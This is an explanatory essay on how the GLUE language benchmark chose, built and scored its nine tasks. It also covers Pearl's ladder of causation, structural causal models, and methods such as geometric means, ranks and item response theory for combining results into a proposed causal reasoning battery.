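# The GLUE Benchmark and the Proposal for a Causal Counterpart

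## Language benchmarks and the ladder of causation

GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, is a set of nine tests of how well a computer program understands written English. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled it from datasets the field already used and averaged each program's nine results into a single score. In *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2024) proposed a counterpart for causal reasoning, which means working out what causes what, predicting the effect of an action, and judging what would have happened if things had been different. Whether GLUE's method can also measure causal reasoning depends on what a benchmark score can show about any ability, and on whether causal reasoning breaks down into parts that can be tested separately.

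### What a benchmark consists of

A benchmark is a shared test for comparing AI systems. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a combination of datasets and a metric that researchers treat as representing some task or ability and adopt as a common standard.

One of GLUE's tasks is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A model learns from training data, which are sentence pairs with the right answer attached, and is then tested on further pairs. For several tasks, the organisers keep the right answers to the test pairs, called the test labels, private so that teams cannot train on them. A team runs its model on the test pairs and uploads the model's answers to a website, which compares them with the labels and calculates the metric. For this task the metric is accuracy, the share of right answers. A public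 leaderboard then ranks the models. A fixed set of such tasks that every model takes, with the results reported together, is called a battery.

Raji and colleagues adopt the computational linguist David Schlangen's observation that a task has both a description ("decide whether the second sentence follows from the first") and a dataset of examples that should fit the description. A model's score measures its performance on the examples, but people who quote the score usually have the description in mind. Construct validity is how well a test captures the ability it names. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmark articles, uses an intelligence benchmark as an example. If the benchmark's construct validity is high, a model that does well on it is in some sense intelligent, but if it is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading.

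### Training a model for each task, and prompting one model

In 2018, teams that entered GLUE trained their models on its tasks. Wang and colleagues built baseline models with a shared component that turned a sentence into a list of numbers and, on top of it, a separate small network for each task. Each small network could give only the answers its task allowed, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. These models needed labelled examples and more training before they could answer a new kind of question.

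Developers now train one large model on a huge quantity of general text, and evaluators test it by typing questions in ordinary words, as prompts. The same model does every task without being changed. A battery of causal tests for today's language models would work this way.

Thousands of labelled examples used to show a model what a benchmark's organisers meant by "follows from". A prompted model has only the wording of the question and perhaps a few examples, so the wording becomes part of the test. Wang and colleagues also deliberately included several tasks with few training examples in GLUE, because they expected that only models that could transfer knowledge from elsewhere would do well on them. A benchmark made up of prompts has no training set to limit, so its difficulty must come from the questions.

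It is also harder to keep test data separate from training data. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, define a test dataset as one that is separate from the training data. GLUE's organisers could arrange this for their own datasets, but nobody can easily guarantee it for a model trained on a large part of the public web, where the test questions may have been available for years.

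### The ladder of causation

Raji and colleagues also argue that a real test of general ability would draw its tasks from a theory of that ability, whereas GLUE's tasks look to them like "samples of convenience". Wang and colleagues said openly that they chose existing datasets because the field already accepted them as challenging and interesting. A benchmark for causal reasoning would have an advantage here, because a mathematical theory already sorts causal questions into kinds.

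Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed much of that theory. In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie arrange causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. The lowest rung, association or "seeing", concerns what we can learn about one thing by observing another. The second, intervention or "doing", concerns what will happen if someone acts. The top rung, counterfactuals or "imagining", concerns what would have happened if things had gone differently.

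Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, take one invented drug through all three. A quarter of the patients with a certain disease have a natural resistance to it, which nobody records. Of the resistant patients 95% have high blood pressure, and none of the others do. Doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and to 10% of the rest. Every resistant patient who takes it survives, and every other patient who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70% of the resistant patients survive and 30% of the others. For 10,000 patients, that comes to:

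| Patients | Took the drug | Of these, survived | Did not take it | Of these, survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant (2,500) | 2,150 | 2,150 | 350 | 245 |
| Not resistant (7,500) | 750 | 0 | 6,750 | 2,025 |
| All (10,000) | 2,900 | 2,150 | 7,100 | 2,270 |

At the level of *seeing*, the question is whether patients who take the drug survive more often. They do: 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't take it. A hospital that had only the bottom row of the table would think the drug helps.

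*Doing.* If we gave the drug to everybody, the 2,500 resistant patients would live and the others would die, so 25% would survive. If we gave it to nobody, 1,750 resistant patients and 2,250 others would live, so 40% would survive. The drug looked good in the records because doctors gave it mostly to people who already had better chances.

*Imagining.* One patient took the drug and survived. The chance that she would have survived without it is 70%, because only resistant patients survive the drug, and 70% of them survive without it. Of the 4,830 patients who went without the drug and died, only 105 were resistant, so the drug would have saved about 2% of them. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that the doctors knew what they were doing, even though giving the drug to everyone would be disastrous.

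All of these figures are correct, but someone who mistakes a question about doing for one about seeing will recommend a policy that leads to 1,500 more deaths per 10,000 people. In a prompt, the two questions may differ by only a few words, such as "patients who took the drug" and "if we gave patients the drug".

### Causal graphs and structural causal models

To answer the questions about doing and imagining, we needed to know how each fact about a patient came about, and there are two standard ways to write that down. A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly causes B, with no loops. A structural causal model is more detailed. It is a set of equations that fix how each variable arises from its causes and from chance. (This sense of "model" has nothing to do with language models.)

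For example, let X be 1 if a patient takes a drug and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. Let U be a background variable that is 1 for a random half of patients and 0 for the rest. In the equations below, the arrow means "takes its value from".

In the *cure model*, chance decides who takes the drug, and the drug decides who recovers:

X ← U
Y ← X

Its causal graph is X → Y.

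In the *mild-case model*, U marks the patients whose illness is mild. They ask for the drug, and they get better whatever they take:

X ← U
Y ← U

Here the graph has no arrow from X to Y. In *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, Yang (a different Yang from the one behind the causal battery) and Bareinboim draw a dashed two-headed arrow between variables that share a background cause, as X and Y do here.

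Both models produce the same records. Half of the patients took the drug and recovered, and the other half did neither. In the notation of probability,

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 1 and P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0,

where the upright bar means "given that we see". For a question about action Pearl adds the word *do*. P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is the probability of recovery if somebody makes every patient take the drug, whatever the patients would have done by themselves. To calculate it, strike out the equation for X, write X ← 1 in its place and leave the other equations alone. On the graph, the same step means deleting every arrow that points to X.

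In the cure model, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 1 and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) is 0, as in the records. In the mild-case model, both probabilities are ½, because recovery still depends on the coin. No number of records would be enough to tell which model is true.

A randomised trial, in which chance alone decides who gets the drug, would settle that, but trials have a blind spot of their own. Suppose that half of the patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. Perhaps the drug does nothing. Perhaps it cures the half who would have stayed ill and harms the half who would have recovered. The trial looks the same either way. Now take a patient who had the drug and stayed ill, and ask for

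P(Yₓ₌₀ = 1 | X = 1, Y = 0),

the probability that this patient would have recovered without the drug, given that he took it and did not recover. If the drug does nothing, the answer is 0. If it cures one half and harms the other, the answer is 1.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such gaps are the normal case. If one draws a structural causal model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that the facts on one rung answer every question on the rung above is zero. The cure model is an exception because Y always copies X, so a trial and the records together determine the counterfactuals too.

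Analysts get from seeing to doing by adding knowledge that the data do not contain, usually in the form of a causal graph. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives a simple case. If a third variable Z affects both X and Y, and the two have no other common cause, then

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z).

The formula averages the recovery rates among the treated at each value of Z, weighting each rate by how common that value is in the whole population. Working out whether such a formula exists, and what it is, is called identification.

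The formula also works for the invented drug, with blood pressure as Z, because resistance affects what doctors prescribe only through blood pressure. Patients with high blood pressure make up 23.75% of the population, and all of them survive if treated. Among the remaining 76.25%, about 1.6% of the treated survive. The weighted average is 25%, which matches the survival rate when everybody is given the drug. The calculation requires only ordinary records and the right graph.

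Pearl concluded from this in 2018 that learning machines could not reason about interventions because they only fit patterns in observed data. If this were true of every system that learns from text, a causal battery would be pointless because we would already know the result. But the theorem only limits what follows from data on one rung when nothing else is available. Text contains much more, including reports of experiments and explicit statements about what causes what, and a test question can spell out the whole graph. We have to test whether a given language model makes good use of this information.

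### A minimal but exhaustive set

Yang and colleagues proposed the Causal Language Understanding Evaluation (CLUE), which they describe as a "minimal but exhaustive set of tasks" that a language model should be able to complete to count as successful at causal reasoning. They reviewed existing causal tests and set criteria for better ones, but they did not build the battery.

A battery of tasks is exhaustive if it covers every kind of causal reasoning, and minimal if none of its tasks is redundant. A hundred tasks about association would be neither. A battery with one task for each rung would be small but might not be exhaustive, because a model could pass it when the prompt supplies the causal graph and still be unable to work out a graph itself.

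An "exhaustive" battery has to cover every kind of question, and someone has to decide what the kinds are. It cannot include every individual question, since Pearl and Mackenzie estimate that even ten yes-or-no variables allow roughly 30 million different queries about seeing and doing.

A minimal benchmark that kept only counterfactual tasks could miss some of a language model's causal skills. A model that fails every counterfactual task may still predict the effects of actions quite well, and a benchmark without intervention tasks would not detect this. Pearl shows that a causal model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions and associations, but this result is about sets of equations, and a language model's skills need not follow the same order.

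## How GLUE's nine tasks were chosen and built

Wang and colleagues claimed that GLUE's nine tasks were varied and difficult, but they did not call the set minimal or exhaustive. Four of the tasks ask some version of whether one sentence follows from another, and two more ask whether two texts mean the same thing, which is more repetition than a minimal set would have.

### The selection rules

Wang and colleagues chose from datasets that the field already accepted, looking for variety in the kind of text, the number of training examples and the difficulty. Every item had to be one sentence or a pair of sentences, with a label or a number as the answer.

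The format rule let teams enter almost any kind of program that could read one or two sentences and return an answer. It also excluded much of what people do with language, such as writing, following a conversation and keeping track of a long document.

An earlier collection, SentEval, also used existing tasks with one or two sentences, but it accepts only programs that turn each sentence into a list of numbers, which a simple classifier then uses to answer. Wang and colleagues objected that the best systems of the time compared two sentences word by word, which SentEval does not allow. They also found its tasks too similar, since many concern sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative), while GLUE has only one sentiment task. They thought other SentEval tasks were so nearly solved that researchers could learn little from the scores.

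After GLUE's launch, McCann and colleagues published a more ambitious benchmark, decaNLP. They presented ten tasks, including summarising and translating a request into database code, as questions about a text, so that one system could answer them all in the same way. Wang and colleagues thought GLUE more practical in the short run because it rewarded teams for improving the kinds of method they already used. The prompted models that evaluators test today are closer to decaNLP's approach than to GLUE's.

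### The nine tasks

The examples and sizes in this table come from the datasets as Wang and colleagues released them.

| Task | What the model must decide | Example | Training examples | Test examples | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability) | Is this acceptable English? | "Our friends won't buy this analysis, let alone the next one we propose." Yes | 8,551 | 1,063 | Matthews correlation |
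| SST-2 (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | Is this text from a film review positive or negative? | "hide new secretions from the parental units" Negative | 67,349 | 1,821 | Accuracy |
| MRPC (Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus) | Do two sentences from the news mean the same? | "Amrozi accused his brother, whom he called 'the witness' …" and "Referring to him as only 'the witness', Amrozi accused his brother …" Yes | 3,668 | 1,725 | Accuracy and F1 |
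| QQP (Quora Question Pairs) | Do two questions mean the same? | "How is the life of a math student?" and "Which level … is enough for the exam jlpt5?" No | 363,846 | 390,965 | Accuracy and F1 |
| STS-B (Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark) | How similar are two sentences, on a scale up to 5? | "A plane is taking off." and "An air plane is taking off." 5 | 5,749 | 1,379 | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
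| MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference) | Does the first sentence entail the second, contradict it, or neither? | "Conceptually cream skimming has two basic dimensions - product and geography." and "Product and geography are what make cream skimming work." Neither | 392,702 | 19,643 | Accuracy on two test sets |
| QNLI (Question-answering NLI) | Does this sentence contain the answer to the question? | "When did the third Digimon series begin?" and a sentence about the series' darker story. No | 104,743 | 5,463 | Accuracy |
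| RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) | Does the second sentence follow from the first? | "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet." and "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq." No | 2,490 | 3,000 | Accuracy |
| WNLI (Winograd NLI) | Does the second sentence follow, once the reader has worked out what a pronoun refers to? | "I stuck a pin through a carrot", then "When I pulled the pin out, it had a hole"; the second sentence is "The carrot had a hole." Yes | 635 (634 in the paper) | 146 | Accuracy |

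Accuracy alone would overrate a poor model on some of these datasets. In QQP, 63% of the pairs have different meanings, so a model that always answered "no" would be right about 63% of the time. For QQP and MRPC, GLUE therefore adds F1, which combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true matches it finds. A model that always answers "no" gets an F1 of 0 because it finds no matches. The Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1, and uninformed guessing gives 0. For STS-B, the Pearson and Spearman correlations measure how closely a model's ratings rise and fall with people's. Pearson's uses the ratings themselves, while Spearman's uses only their order.

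The tasks use texts from quite different sources. CoLA's sentences come from books and articles on linguistic theory, while the first sentence in each MNLI pair comes from one of ten kinds of text, including fiction, government reports and transcribed speech. MNLI has one test set with the kinds of text found in its training data and another with different kinds, so researchers can see how well a model performs on unfamiliar kinds of text.

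RTE combines data from four contests in an annual series. Wang and colleagues left out the fourth contest because its data were not public, and the sixth and seventh because they had a different format. Some contests had separate labels for a second sentence that contradicts the first and a second sentence that may or may not be true given the first. Wang and colleagues merged these two labels into "does not follow", which is why the Iraq example in the table is labeled "no" although the two headlines contradict each other.

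### Question-answering passages as sentence pairs

QNLI comes from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a reading test in which people wrote questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and a program had to find the words that answered them. Wang and colleagues turned it into sentence pairs by matching each question with every sentence of its paragraph and asking whether that sentence contains the answer. They threw out sentences that shared few words with the question. The model no longer has to pick out the exact answer, but the answer may not be there, and the sentence with the most words in common may not be the right one.

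They then balanced the "yes" and "no" answers by choosing cases where the sentence most similar to the question was a wrong one, and an equal number where the right sentence was the most similar but a distractor was a close second. A question could therefore appear twice, once with its answer and once with a distractor.

Some teams pair up the QNLI items that share a question. *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (2019) treats QNLI as a ranking task, in which the model only has to rank the sentence with the answer above the one without it. If a model gives the right sentence a 40% chance of containing the answer and the distractor a 20% chance, judging them separately produces two "no" answers, one of them wrong. If exactly one answer must be "yes", the model gets both right. *FreeLB* (2019) matches items that repeat the same question, then answers "yes" for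 the one with the higher score and "no" for the other.

The organisers released a revised QNLI test set by May 2019. *The Microsoft Toolkit of Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (2020) lists "QNLI v1.0" as a ranking task and the later QNLI as ordinary classification, which suggests that the organisers wanted the revision to stop systems from treating the task as ranking. The revision did not make the question itself harder. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reports that the larger version of Google's language model BERT scored 1.6 points higher on the new test set than on the old one.

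Ranking continued after the revision. *RoBERTa* (2019), which presents an improved version of BERT, reports a QNLI score of 98.9% on the test set with ranking and 94.7% on the development set without it. The higher score also comes from combining several models, but combining models added at most 1.6 points on the other eight tasks, so most of the difference on QNLI is probably due to ranking.

### Pronoun puzzles as sentence pairs

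WNLI started as a set of puzzles that the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed as an alternative to the Turing test. Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches*, give the original example, by Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but if we change "feared" to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a program cannot use it to find the answer, and Levesque expected that the program would need common sense.

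Wang and colleagues replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and asked whether the new sentence follows from the original. "The demonstrators feared violence", for example, does not follow. Because the model judges each candidate separately, it can accept both or reject both, which was not possible in the original puzzle. Wang and colleagues warned that a model's score on WNLI does not correspond systematically to its score on the original puzzles.

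Kocijan and colleagues note that the examples are much easier when a model treats them as pronoun puzzles again. *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019) converts them back automatically. The second sentence of each example is a piece of the first with the pronoun replaced, so a program can find the matching piece and recover the pronoun. GLUE's successor, *SuperGLUE* (2019), uses the same puzzles in their pronoun form.

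The QNLI and WNLI conversions both turned a choice between candidates into separate yes-or-no questions, and teams did better when they restored the choice. In QNLI this let them avoid the task the organisers intended, but in WNLI it restored the test Levesque had wanted.

WNLI has another oddity in its development set, the 71 labelled examples that teams use to check a model before they submit its test answers. Some of the second sentences also appear in the training set, with the opposite answer. Suppose the training set pairs "Maria beat Ines, so she took home the cup" with "Maria took home the cup", which follows. The development set might then pair the same second sentence with "Maria lost to Ines, so she took home the cup", from which it does not follow. A model that has simply memorised "yes" for "Maria took home the cup" will get the development example wrong.

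Some of the baseline models that Wang and colleagues trained scored far below chance on this development set, and two of them got 7 of 71 answers right (9.9%). A team that relied on the set to choose between versions of its model could easily choose badly.

Wang and colleagues call this "a data quirk" in their description of the dataset. *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025) instead describes the development examples as deliberately altered training examples, and treats leaving WNLI out of GLUE results as standard practice. Researchers who follow this practice report results on eight tasks, omitting the one that GLUE's organisers included to test common sense.

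### Why some training sets are small

The training sets range from 634 examples to almost 393,000. Wang and colleagues expected the small ones to favour models that share knowledge between tasks. For example, RTE and MNLI both ask whether one sentence follows from another, but MNLI has more than 150 times as many training examples, so a model can use what it learns from MNLI on RTE.

Nangia and Bowman compared people with models on MNLI and RTE. People scored about the same on each, with 92.0% on MNLI's first test set and 93.6% on RTE. BERT, trained separately for each task, got 86.7% and 70.1%. A variant of BERT trained on all the sentence-pair tasks together reached 85.1% on RTE, so at least for this pair, shared knowledge did help on the task with the small training set.

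To test how much the amount of training data matters, Nangia and Bowman also trained BERT on at most 500 examples per task. Its accuracy on MNLI's first test set fell from 86.7% to 61.8%, and its average over the nine tasks fell from 80.5 to 68.5. GLUE therefore partly measured how many examples a model needed to learn a task. The people in their comparison had seen only brief instructions and 20 examples.

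The plan worked less well for WNLI, where training on the other GLUE tasks did not help the joint model. It scored 65.1%, the same score it would get by always answering "no". About 65% of the test answers are "no", although the training set has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. The other tasks probably didn't help because none of them trains a model to work out what a pronoun refers to. *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for Winograd Schema Challenge* gets useful training data from a collection of pronoun problems outside GLUE.

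### Hidden test labels

Wang and colleagues had unpublished test labels for four tasks. The creators of CoLA, QQP and MNLI shared theirs privately, and the creators of the pronoun puzzles used in WNLI supplied new puzzles based on fiction books. The labels for the other five tasks had already been public in some form, so they were less secret. Having private test labels matters particularly for WNLI, because Kocijan and colleagues found that its training and development examples largely overlap with a public collection of puzzles, while its test examples do not.

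Teams can still infer hidden labels from their scores. With unlimited submissions, a team could change a few answers and keep the changes that raised its score. GLUE's website therefore limits each user to two submissions a day.

The organisers still have not released the test labels, so *EmbBERT* (2025), for instance, uses the development sets as test sets. This is convenient, but it loses the protection of hidden labels, since anyone can download the development labels.

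### The diagnostic set

GLUE also includes a diagnostic set of sentence pairs for finding out which features of language a model handles badly. It does not count towards the GLUE score. Wang and colleagues wrote 100 pairs from each of four sources (news, the discussion site Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers) and made up another 150. Each pair gives two examples, because the model is tested on whether the first sentence entails the second and on whether the second entails the first. That makes 1,100 examples, though the released file has 1,104.

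Each pair starts with a sentence that can show a particular feature of language, which is then edited as little as possible. One pair is "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird". The first does not entail the second, since the speaker may have seen hummingbirds in flight, but the second entails the first. The two sentences share almost all their words, so a model that only counts shared words cannot get both directions right.

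Each example has tags from one or more of four broad categories:

| Category | Examples | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical semantics | 368 | Word meaning. If John married Gary, then Gary married John, but John can like Gary without Gary liking him. |
| Predicate-argument structure | 424 | How the parts of a sentence fit together. If Jake broke the vase, the vase broke, but Jake did not. |
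| Logic | 364 | Words such as "no", "all" and "if". Someone with no pet squirrels has no happy pet squirrels, but may have a cat. |
| Knowledge | 284 | Common sense and facts about the world. |

The counts add up to more than 1,100 because one example can belong to several categories.

Wang and colleagues also checked the diagnostic set for shortcuts, surface features that give away the answer. Other researchers had found that in sentence pairs written by paid online workers, a program could often guess the label from the second sentence alone. Wang and colleagues trained two simple classifiers on only the second sentences of such pairs, one using MNLI and the other using an older dataset, SNLI. On the diagnostic set, the MNLI classifier got 36.4% right and the SNLI classifier got 32.7%, compared with about 33% for random guessing among the three possible answers.

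This check rules out only one kind of shortcut, because the classifiers could detect only cues that appear in the second sentence and that the diagnostic set shares with MNLI or SNLI. It does not show whether the nine scored tasks contain shortcuts, including MNLI, the largest source of training examples, which paid online workers produced.

Wang and colleagues did not intend the diagnostic set as a benchmark, and warned against comparing one model's results across categories. Comparing several models on the same category makes more sense. To get a human reference score, they asked six language researchers to label 100 of the examples. The researchers averaged 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

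Wang and colleagues claimed that entailment questions can evaluate "the full set of skills involved in (ungrounded) sentence understanding", where "ungrounded" means that the text has no link to anything seen or heard. This claim is about the question format. They did not say that their 1,100 examples cover all of those skills, and they wrote that their categories follow no particular linguistic theory and that others could reasonably draw them differently.

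Other diagnostic sets group language features differently. FraCaS, the 1990s test suite on which Wang and colleagues based their list of features, has its own divisions. An Arabic set gives quantification (the meaning of words like "all" and "some") its own category, and a Chinese set has nine categories with no subdivisions. AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025) compared these sets and found no agreed names for the categories and no standard list of the features that a diagnostic set should cover. Without such a list, nobody can work out what share of English the GLUE examples test.

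## How GLUE turned nine results into one score

GLUE's website reports a team's result on every task and on the diagnostic set, but a team's place on the leaderboard depends on one number, the GLUE score. The website averages twice to get it. If a task has two metrics, their plain average is the task score. The plain average of the nine task scores is the GLUE score:

GLUE score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₉) / 9

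Each s is a task score on a scale where 100 is perfect, so a correlation of 0.336 counts as 33.6. MNLI's two test sets count as two metrics.

The best model that Wang and colleagues trained for the launch learned all nine tasks together and used ELMo, a component that its developers had already trained on a large body of text. Its results were:

| Task | Metrics | Task score | Score without reading |
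|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 33.6 | 33.6 | 0 |
| SST-2 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 50 |
| MRPC | 78.0 and 84.4 | 81.2 | 74.5 |
| QQP | 84.3 and 63.1 | 73.7 | 45.5 |
| STS-B | 74.2 and 72.3 | 73.25 | 0 |
| MNLI | 74.1 and 74.5 | 74.3 | 33.3 |
| QNLI | 79.8 | 79.8 | 50 |
| RTE | 58.9 | 58.9 | 50 |
| WNLI | 65.1 | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| Mean | | 70.0 | 40.9 |

The nine task scores add up to 630.25, and a ninth of that is 70.0.

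### What the average adds together

The last column shows a hypothetical program that ignores the text. On most tasks it always gives whichever single answer scores best, and on STS-B it rates the pairs at random. Its GLUE score would be about 41. This assumes that 68% of the test pairs match in MRPC and 37% in QQP, the shares that Wang and colleagues give for the two datasets. The launch model's 70.0 was therefore about halfway between this program's score and a perfect 100.

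Blind scores differ this much because the metrics have different zero points. Guessing scores 0 on a correlation, 50 on accuracy when there are two equally common answers, and about 33 when there are three. The blind score is highest on MRPC, where a program that always answers "yes" gets 68% accuracy and an F1 of 81. The launch model's 81.2 on MRPC is its second-highest task score, but it is less than 7 points above the blind score. Its lowest task score, 33.6 on CoLA, is more than 33 points above the blind score for that task.

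The choice of metric also affects how much each task counts toward the GLUE score. When two answers are equally common and a model makes both kinds of mistake equally often, the Matthews correlation is twice the accuracy minus one. An accuracy of 80% becomes a correlation of 0.6, and each extra point of accuracy adds two points of correlation. If the organisers had scored RTE by Matthews correlation, as they did CoLA, the launch model's RTE score would have fallen from 58.9 to about 18, lowering its GLUE score by about 4.6 points without any change to its answers.

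### Equal weights, unequal influence

GLUE gave each task the same weight. *SuperGLUE* did the same in 2019, explaining that, "lacking a fair criterion with which to weight the contributions" of the tasks, it took the simple approach. Counting every test question equally would have been worse, because QQP has 390,965 of GLUE's roughly 425,000 test questions. About 92% of the score would then have measured whether a model can tell if two Quora questions mean the same thing.

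Because GLUE weights its tasks equally, each question counts for more in a task with a smaller test set. WNLI has 146 test questions and RTE has 3,000, so one more right answer on WNLI raises the GLUE score as much as about 20 more on RTE. Scores on small test sets are also noisier. A model that would get 90% of all questions like WNLI's right could easily score from 85% to 95% on a given set of 146, which would move its GLUE score by about half a point either way.

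GLUE gives its tasks equal weight, but they don't affect the ranking equally, because a task can only change the order of models whose scores on it differ. None of the launch models did better on WNLI than always answering "no", so Wang and colleagues entered 65.1 for all of them, which added the same 7.2 points to every total and had no effect on the order. On CoLA the launch models' scores ranged from 0 to 35, enough to move a total by almost 4 points. On SST-2 the range was only about 10, enough to move a total by just over 1 point.

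WNLI became decisive in May 2019, when Nangia and Bowman compared the majority answers of paid non-experts with those of the best model on the leaderboard, the jointly trained variant of BERT, which they nicknamed BigBird.

| Task | People | BigBird |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 65.4 |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 95.6 |
| MRPC | 83.55 | 89.65 |
| QQP | 69.95 | 81.15 |
| STS-B | 92.65 | 89.25 |
| MNLI | 92.4 | 87.65 |
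| QNLI | 91.2 | 95.8 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 85.1 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 65.1 |
| Mean of nine | 87.1 | 83.9 |
| Mean without WNLI | 85.9 | 86.2 |

People led by 3.2 points overall. Their 30.8-point lead on WNLI, a task with 146 questions, accounts for all of this, because it adds 3.4 points to an average over nine tasks. On the other eight tasks, people and the model were about level on average.

The eight-task comparison slightly favors BigBird because its QNLI score comes from the revised test set, while people answered questions from the original one. If the revision helped BigBird as much as it helped BERT, BigBird's mean over the eight tasks would be 86.0 with the original questions, which is still level with the human mean.

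Two months later, *SuperGLUE* reported that the best models had reached 90.4 on WNLI. With that score and no change on any other task, BigBird's total would have risen from 83.9 to 86.7.

### Geometric means, ranks and votes

Suppose a causal battery had one task for each rung of the ladder of causation, and three models took it:

| Model | Seeing | Doing | Imagining | Mean | Geometric mean | Average rank |
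|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 95 | 40 | 76.7 | 71.2 | 2.0 |
| B | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 2.3 |
| C | 96 | 96 | 20 | 70.7 | 56.9 | 1.7 |

GLUE's method puts A first. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product of the three scores, puts B first. Ranking the models on each task and averaging the ranks puts C first.

A low score on any one task pulls the geometric mean down sharply. Going from 20 to 40 on imagining doubles the product of the scores, while going from 75 to 95 on seeing raises it by about a quarter. This would suit a battery whose tasks are all essential, but it fits GLUE badly. Two of the launch models scored exactly 0 on CoLA, so their geometric means would be 0 despite GLUE scores of 61.3 and 58.9. CoLA is scored by Matthews correlation, which can be negative, and then the geometric mean may not exist.

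Ranks avoid the problem of mixed metrics because only the order on each task matters, but they ignore the size of every gap. C's one-point leads over A on seeing and doing therefore count for more than A's 20-point lead on imagining. The result can also depend on which other models take part, even when A and C give the same answers as before. If two weak models enter, each with 10 on seeing and doing and 30 on imagining, C falls from third to fifth on imagining and its average rank worsens to 2.3. A stays at 2.0 and takes first place.

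Voting compares two models at a time, and the one that scores higher on more tasks wins. C beats both A and B by two tasks to one, and adding weak models cannot change that. But with different scores on the three tasks, A could beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each by two to one, which leaves no winner. For GLUE in May 2019, voting would have been steadier than the mean, because people beat BigBird by six tasks to three with WNLI and by five to three without it.

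The choice between these methods depends on whether strength on one task can make up for weakness on another. GLUE's mean lets a gain on one task offset a loss on another, point for point, while a rule that a model must pass every task allows no offsetting. The invented drug looked good in the hospital's records but would have killed patients if everyone had taken it, so a model's skill at reading the records would not make up for a wrong answer about that policy.

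### Item response theory

All of these methods treat the questions within a task as interchangeable. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates how much each question reveals about whoever answers it. Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, applied it to 29 language datasets. They model the probability that model i answers question j correctly as

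p_j(θ_i) = γ_j + (1 − γ_j) / (1 + e^(−α_j(θ_i − β_j)))

Here θ_i is the model's ability and β_j is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The discrimination α_j sets how steeply the chance of a right answer rises as ability passes the difficulty, and γ_j is the chance that a very weak model guesses right. For a question with three possible answers, γ_j might be ⅓, and a model whose ability equals the difficulty would then have a ⅔ chance of answering correctly.

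Analysts can't observe any of these numbers directly, so they collect many models' right and wrong answers to the same questions and look for the values that best fit those answers. Vania and colleagues used 18 models, each at five stages of training, which gave them 90 answers to every question.

The result can reverse the ranking given by a simple count of right answers. Suppose three equally difficult questions can't be answered by guessing and have discriminations of 2, 0.5 and 0.5. One model answers only the first correctly, and another answers only the other two. With the difficulties set at 0, the most likely ability is about 0.47 for the first model and −0.47 for the second, because a right answer to a question with high discrimination is much stronger evidence of ability.

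If every question has the same discrimination and guessing plays no part, the method becomes the Rasch model, and only the number of right answers matters. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, calls this the sufficiency of sum scores. A plain total is then enough to rank models that all answered the same questions.

A drawback of the method for a causal battery is that it assumes a single ability. A question gets a high discrimination when models that do well on the rest of the battery also do well on it. If skill at counterfactuals were largely separate from the other causal skills, and most of the questions tested those other skills, counterfactual questions would get low discriminations and barely affect the result.

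### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The same kind of curve can describe whole benchmarks instead of single questions. The research group Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They predict the score of model m on benchmark b as

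score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the slope of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Unlike GLUE, this method does not need every model to take every test. Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 1, a hard one has difficulty 3, and both have a slope of 3. A model that took only the easy test and got 95% has a capability of about 2, and so does a model that took only the hard test and got 5%. The method estimates how much harder the second test is from models that took both. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, fewer than one in five of the possible combinations. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

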